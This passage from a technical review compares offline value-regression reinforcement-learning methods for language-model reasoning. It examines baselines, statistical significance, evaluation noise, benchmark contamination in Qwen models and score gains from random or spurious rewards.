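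*KARL* presents this training as cheaper and simpler than online GRPO, partly because the researchers could reuse each dataset to test different settings. But it doesn't include a GRPO run, and the only other training method it tests is supervised imitation of two single-task agents, also trained with OAPL. The results show that OAPL works on a large model with very few refreshes, but they don't show that GRPO would have done worse.

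#### Mathematics with one fixed dataset

In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) never refreshed their training data. They began with a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned from 666,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528, and used it to generate eight answers to each of 6,068 difficult problems. After filtering, the dataset contained 14,512 correct answers and 15,703 wrong ones. The researchers trained the model on this dataset for 800 updates, about 3.4 passes through the data.

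The model's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gains are about 1.6 and 0.4 problems. The model's answers also became much longer, with the average on AIME 2025 rising from about 26,000 tokens to 40,000.

This is evidence for offline training but not for learning a value function, because the loss has no value estimate. It also has no KL penalty or importance weights, and is essentially Off-RL, the policy-gradient method that Oh and colleagues tested.

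Lu and colleagues describe their method as more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they compare their results only with published scores for other models trained on different data. They expect fixed data to work best for models that are already strong, since the policy can't build on solutions it finds during training.

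## What can these benchmarks, model sizes and baselines show?

Most groups that tested value regression trained their own baselines, though Lu and colleagues did not, and no group trained every baseline. A dash in the table marks a missing comparison. Supervised fine-tuning counts as a baseline only if the researchers trained it as an alternative, not if they only used a supervised model as the starting point.

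| Method | Tested by | Supervised fine-tuning | Rejection sampling | DPO | KTO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | Richemond and colleagues | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| DRO | Ji and colleagues | Gemma only | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| OREO | Wang and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | Mathematics only | – | – |
| DQO | Ji and colleagues | Gemma only | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| DQO | Wang and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
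| A\*-PO | Brantley and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| A\*-PO on fixed data | Oh and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| TBRM | Yuan and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| TBRM | Cheng and colleagues | Followed by DAPO | – | Yes | – | Yes | Variants only |
| TBRM | Li | – | – | – | – | – | RLOO, a relative |
| OAPL | Ritter and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

The table lists no comparison with PPO or GRPO for any of the three methods that train a value network on fixed data. It also lists no comparison with rejection sampling for the three methods that drop the value network, although rejection sampling was the baseline that came closest to OREO in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues come closest to linking the two halves of the table, because they trained DPO, PPO and several regression methods on the same problems.

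In these studies, all of OREO's results, DRO-V's win over KTO, A\*-PO's results on fresh data and OAPL's lead over GRPO come only from the methods' own developers. The other groups were not neutral either, because each was proposing its own method or modification, so their results are more persuasive when they favour a rival. For example, Cheng and colleagues found TBRM ahead of PPO, though they had no obvious reason to favour TBRM.

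### Are the gaps larger than chance?

A test set is a sample of the problems that a model might face, so part of any gap between two scores is luck. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of problems. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap gives a 95% interval. The table applies this to the main results for OREO and A\*-PO, in percentage points.

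| Comparison | Problems | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OREO over rejection sampling, GSM8K, 1.5B | 1,319 | 2.4 | 1.7 | −0.9 to 5.7 |
| OREO over rejection sampling, GSM8K, 7B | 1,319 | 2.3 | 1.4 | −0.4 to 5.0 |
| OREO over rejection sampling, MATH, 1.5B | 5,000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 4.2 |
| OREO over rejection sampling, MATH, 7B | 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| OREO over DPO, unseen ALFWorld tasks | 134 | 9.7 | 5.3 | −0.7 to 20.1 |
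| A\*-PO over GRPO, MATH500, 1.5B | 500 | −0.2 | 3.1 | −6.3 to 5.9 |
| A\*-PO over GRPO, MATH500, 3B | 500 | 0.2 | 3.0 | −5.7 to 6.1 |
| A\*-PO over GRPO, MATH500, 7B | 500 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −2.4 to 8.4 |

OREO's lead in mathematics is probably not just luck in the choice of test problems. The MATH intervals barely exclude zero and the GSM8K intervals include it, but all four gaps favor OREO. Pooling the 6,319 problems in the two tests gives a lead of 2.2 points for the 1.5B model and 2.1 for the 7B model, each with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The nearly ten-point lead in ALFWorld is larger but less certain, because it amounts to 13 tasks out of 134. The MATH500 results don't distinguish A\*-PO from GRPO at any model size.

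A paired test would be more sensitive because it compares the models only on problems that one solves and the other fails. Two models that share a starting point tend to solve many of the same problems, which don't help show which model is better. OREO's 2.4-point lead on GSM8K is a net gain of about 32 problems. The calculation above in effect assumes that the two models disagree on about 480 problems. If they disagreed on only 200, the same gain would be 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.4.

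The lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the models' results differed on fewer than about 270 problems. The ALFWorld lead would be significant with fewer than 44 differences, and A\*-PO's lead at 7B with fewer than 59 out of 500. The test requires each model's result on each problem, which can't be recovered from the published averages.

#### Variation between runs

Neither calculation covers variation between training runs. Repeating the training with a different random seed changes the order of the data and the responses sampled, so the new model would solve somewhat different problems. The gap between two methods could change by more than the intervals suggest. Ji and colleagues report a spread for DQO, but it comes from sampling answers with five seeds, not from training five models. Ritter and colleagues trained three models per method, which is better but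 still gives only a rough idea of the spread.

Evaluation also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public models repeatedly and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points across 20 sampling seeds. That test has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, and another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with a second. The paper recommends at least ten seeds for tests this small. A\*-PO's competition scores meet that standard because they are averages over 32 samples, although averaging can't make up for having only 30 problems.

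These effects are most damaging when researchers compare their own measurements with someone else's. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning, and found no significant improvement over the starting model. Ritter and colleagues also had trouble reproducing DeepCoder's published score. Comparisons within one study avoid much of this problem because every method is evaluated the same way.

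Answer checkers can still favour one method over another within a study. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on the 500-problem MATH500 test and accepted no wrong ones. It also notes that the way a program extracts the final answer can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. A method could therefore gain a point or two by teaching the model to write answers in a form the checker recognises, without improving its reasoning.

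### Short solutions and leaked problems

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with short solutions. Brantley and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens of context in their main A\*-PO experiments, Yuan and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per response for TBRM, and Ji and colleagues cut off even their long-solution model at 4,096. By contrast, the model that Lu and colleagues trained averaged about 40,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2025. Estimating the value of partial solutions should help more with long answers, but a value network also has more chances to make errors in a long answer. Results on problems with short solutions can't show which effect is stronger.

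Many of the experiments also use Qwen models, which seem to have been trained on some of the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether they could complete it word for word. The table shows the share of problems each model completed exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
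|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the model, it completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that its training data included many of the older problems.

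Leakage can also come from the close resemblance between MATH's training and test problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math acknowledge possible contamination for this reason. OREO, DQO and A\*-PO were tested on MATH after training on its training set or, in one of DQO's experiments, on related competition problems. A method that memorises its training problems more thoroughly could therefore score higher on the test without reasoning better.

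Leakage affects absolute scores more clearly than rankings, since every method in a study usually starts from the same model. A method could still rank higher by making memorised solutions easier to retrieve, so tests with little sign of leakage are a useful check. On one such test, Minerva Math, which has 272 problems, A\*-PO solved one fewer than GRPO at 1.5B, two more at 3B and three more at 7B. Its lead at 7B is about one percentage point there, compared with three on MATH500.

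The retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues show a similar pattern for reinforcement learning in general. Oat-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 28.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its starting model. On AIME 2025, the two scored 8.8% and 8.7%. Another model, LIMR, gained ten points on the 2024 test and lost one on the 2025 test. Leaked problems may explain the difference between the tests, but the later test was also harder for these models, which makes a small improvement harder to detect.

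Doubts about Qwen matter less for OREO's lead over rejection sampling, which was about two points on both DeepSeekMath-7B and the smaller Qwen model. DQO's developers also used Gemma, and the ALFWorld agent started from MiniCPM. The evidence for A\*-PO is narrower because Brantley and colleagues trained only Qwen models, including one that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

#### Starting scores that are too low

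Some apparent gains come from measuring the starting model badly. Wu and colleagues found that putting questions into the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of Qwen's base models, which had not been trained to hold conversations. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the level it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the starting model prompted with a few worked examples, since adding examples requires no training.

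In the TBRM experiments, the 7B model averaged only two points more than the 1.5B model before training, but about nine to ten points more afterwards. The initial scores may have understated the larger model's ability because it had not yet learned the expected format. If so, part of TBRM's faster early progress could come from learning that format sooner.

Length limits can have the same effect. With a 16,384-token context, Brantley and colleagues measured the distilled 1.5B model at 21.3% on AIME 2024 before training and 29.2% after A\*-PO. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and measured the untrained model at 28.7%. Some of the AIME 2024 gain may therefore have come from learning to finish within the limit. The limit can't explain all of A\*-PO's gains, because on AIME 2025 the two measurements of the untrained model differed by only about one point, and A\*-PO raised the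 score by 5.5 points.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Qwen models can improve even when the reward is random. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only the reward between runs. The table gives the gain in MATH-500 accuracy for each reward, from a starting score of 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
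| Most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random and wrong-answer rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo models. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoning by writing Python code that it can't run. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% or more, even with a meaningless reward. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several model families.

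The gain from coin-toss rewards depends on the starting score. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 64.3% on the same test. From that starting score, the gain would be 6.5 points instead of 21.4 with coin-toss rewards, and about 14 points with correct rewards.

#### Competing explanations

Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to leaked problems. They generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved accuracy steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

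Leakage can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used synthetic problems, with OLMo models saved at different points in their original training, and some runs with random rewards improved greatly. In one experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction apparently prompted useful behaviour that random updates could sometimes strengthen.

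The two findings are compatible because outcomes varied so much between runs. Mao and colleagues also trained models on fixed sets of responses with coin-toss rewards. In one set of 16 runs, the models started at 13.5% and gained an average of 4.5 points, but the best finished at 80.0%. From a single run, a researcher could easily conclude that random rewards do nothing, or that they work extremely well.

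A third explanation, from the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, is that GRPO's clipping favours behaviour to which the model already assigns high probability, whatever the reward. If so, comparisons on Qwen models could overstate the performance of PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, relative to A\*-PO and OAPL, which don't. The advantage would probably be small in A\*-PO's experiments, since clipping rarely takes effect when training takes only a couple of gradient steps per batch. Other researchers reject the clipping explanation. According to Mao and colleagues, one group argues instead that accurate models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers for those rewards to reinforce.

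#### What this means for comparing algorithms

Qwen models' scores depend surprisingly little on the quality of the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, trained using PPO with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

If corrupting 40% of the rewards lowers the score by only four points, a one-point gap between two algorithms is weak evidence that one of them makes better use of the reward. The higher-scoring algorithm may just reinforce the model's existing behavior faster. Repeating each training run with random rewards would show how much of the gain occurs without information about correctness.

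Methods that train on fixed data need this control too. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main training stage and one from slightly later, after training on a more specialised mixture of data had begun. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the earlier model had written the responses, the later model gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the later model had written them, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. The same dataset and training method can therefore give very different results on two closely related models.

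### Do the rankings hold for larger models?

Most of the models in these studies have between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested repeated training, search and variants of OREO only at 1.5 billion parameters, because they had limited computing resources. At 7 billion, the computation needed for a second network was already a constraint, so they used LoRA to train only a small set of added weights in the value network.

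Several studies tested the same methods on a smaller and a larger model, which gives some idea of whether a method's lead holds at the larger size. DRO-V's entry is its win rate in direct comparisons, and the other entries are differences in accuracy.

| Comparison | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against KTO, chat | 63.4% (770M) | 57.5% (3B) |
| OREO over rejection sampling, MATH | 2.2 points (1.5B) | 2.0 points (7B) |
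| A\*-PO over GRPO, four-test average | 0.1 points (1.5B) | 1.2 points (7B) |
| TBRM over GRPO, six-test average | 0.8 points (1.5B) | 1.3 points (7B) |
| DVO over rejection sampling, MATH | 3.1 points (8B) | 5.5 points (70B) |

No lead was reversed, but most of the changes are too small to show a trend. The ranking of the online methods was less stable. On MATH500, GRPO scored highest at 1.5B, REBEL at 3B and A\*-PO at 7B, but the gaps were small enough that they could be due to chance.

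The 70-billion-parameter result is the most useful here because both of DVO's models come from the Llama 3 family. It supports training on values for partial solutions at a much larger model size, but those values came from tree search, so the result doesn't show that a value network trained alongside the policy would do as well. VAPO successfully trained such a network at 32 billion parameters, but it used online reinforcement learning.

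#### Kimi K2 and the group average

The regression loss itself has reached much larger models. Ritter and colleagues list Kimi K2, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the systems that use a squared-error loss of this kind. It replaces the estimate of V\* with a baseline computed from the other responses to the same prompt. In the notation used for OAPL, the loss has the form

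Σ_i (β log(π(y_i|x)/π_old(y_i|x)) − (r(x, y_i) − r̄(x)))²

where π_old is the policy that generated the responses and r̄(x) is the group's average reward. The two baselines are similar in practice, because the large β that OAPL uses to estimate V\* already brings its estimate close to this average.

Kimi K2 is therefore evidence that developers find squared regression practical at scale, but not that estimating V\* helps. It also can't show that the loss is better than GRPO's, because many other choices went into the model. KARL did estimate V\* for a large model, a search agent, but doesn't report a comparison run that used the group average instead.

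Ritter and colleagues name training value functions on off-policy data as a future direction because it could improve credit assignment, so learned values may return in this line of work.

#### Longer training

The ranking of methods can also change during training, even at a fixed model size. A shorter version of the rejection-sampling experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, for example, would not have shown the benefit of fresh responses. Similarly, a method that trains on fixed data could look competitive with PPO after a few hundred updates and fall behind later.

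A model's accuracy before training poorly predicts what longer training will achieve. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo models that both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one model and 55% from the other. To test whether OREO's or A\*-PO's lead persists, researchers would therefore need to train more than one starting model at several training budgets and retune the rival methods at each budget.
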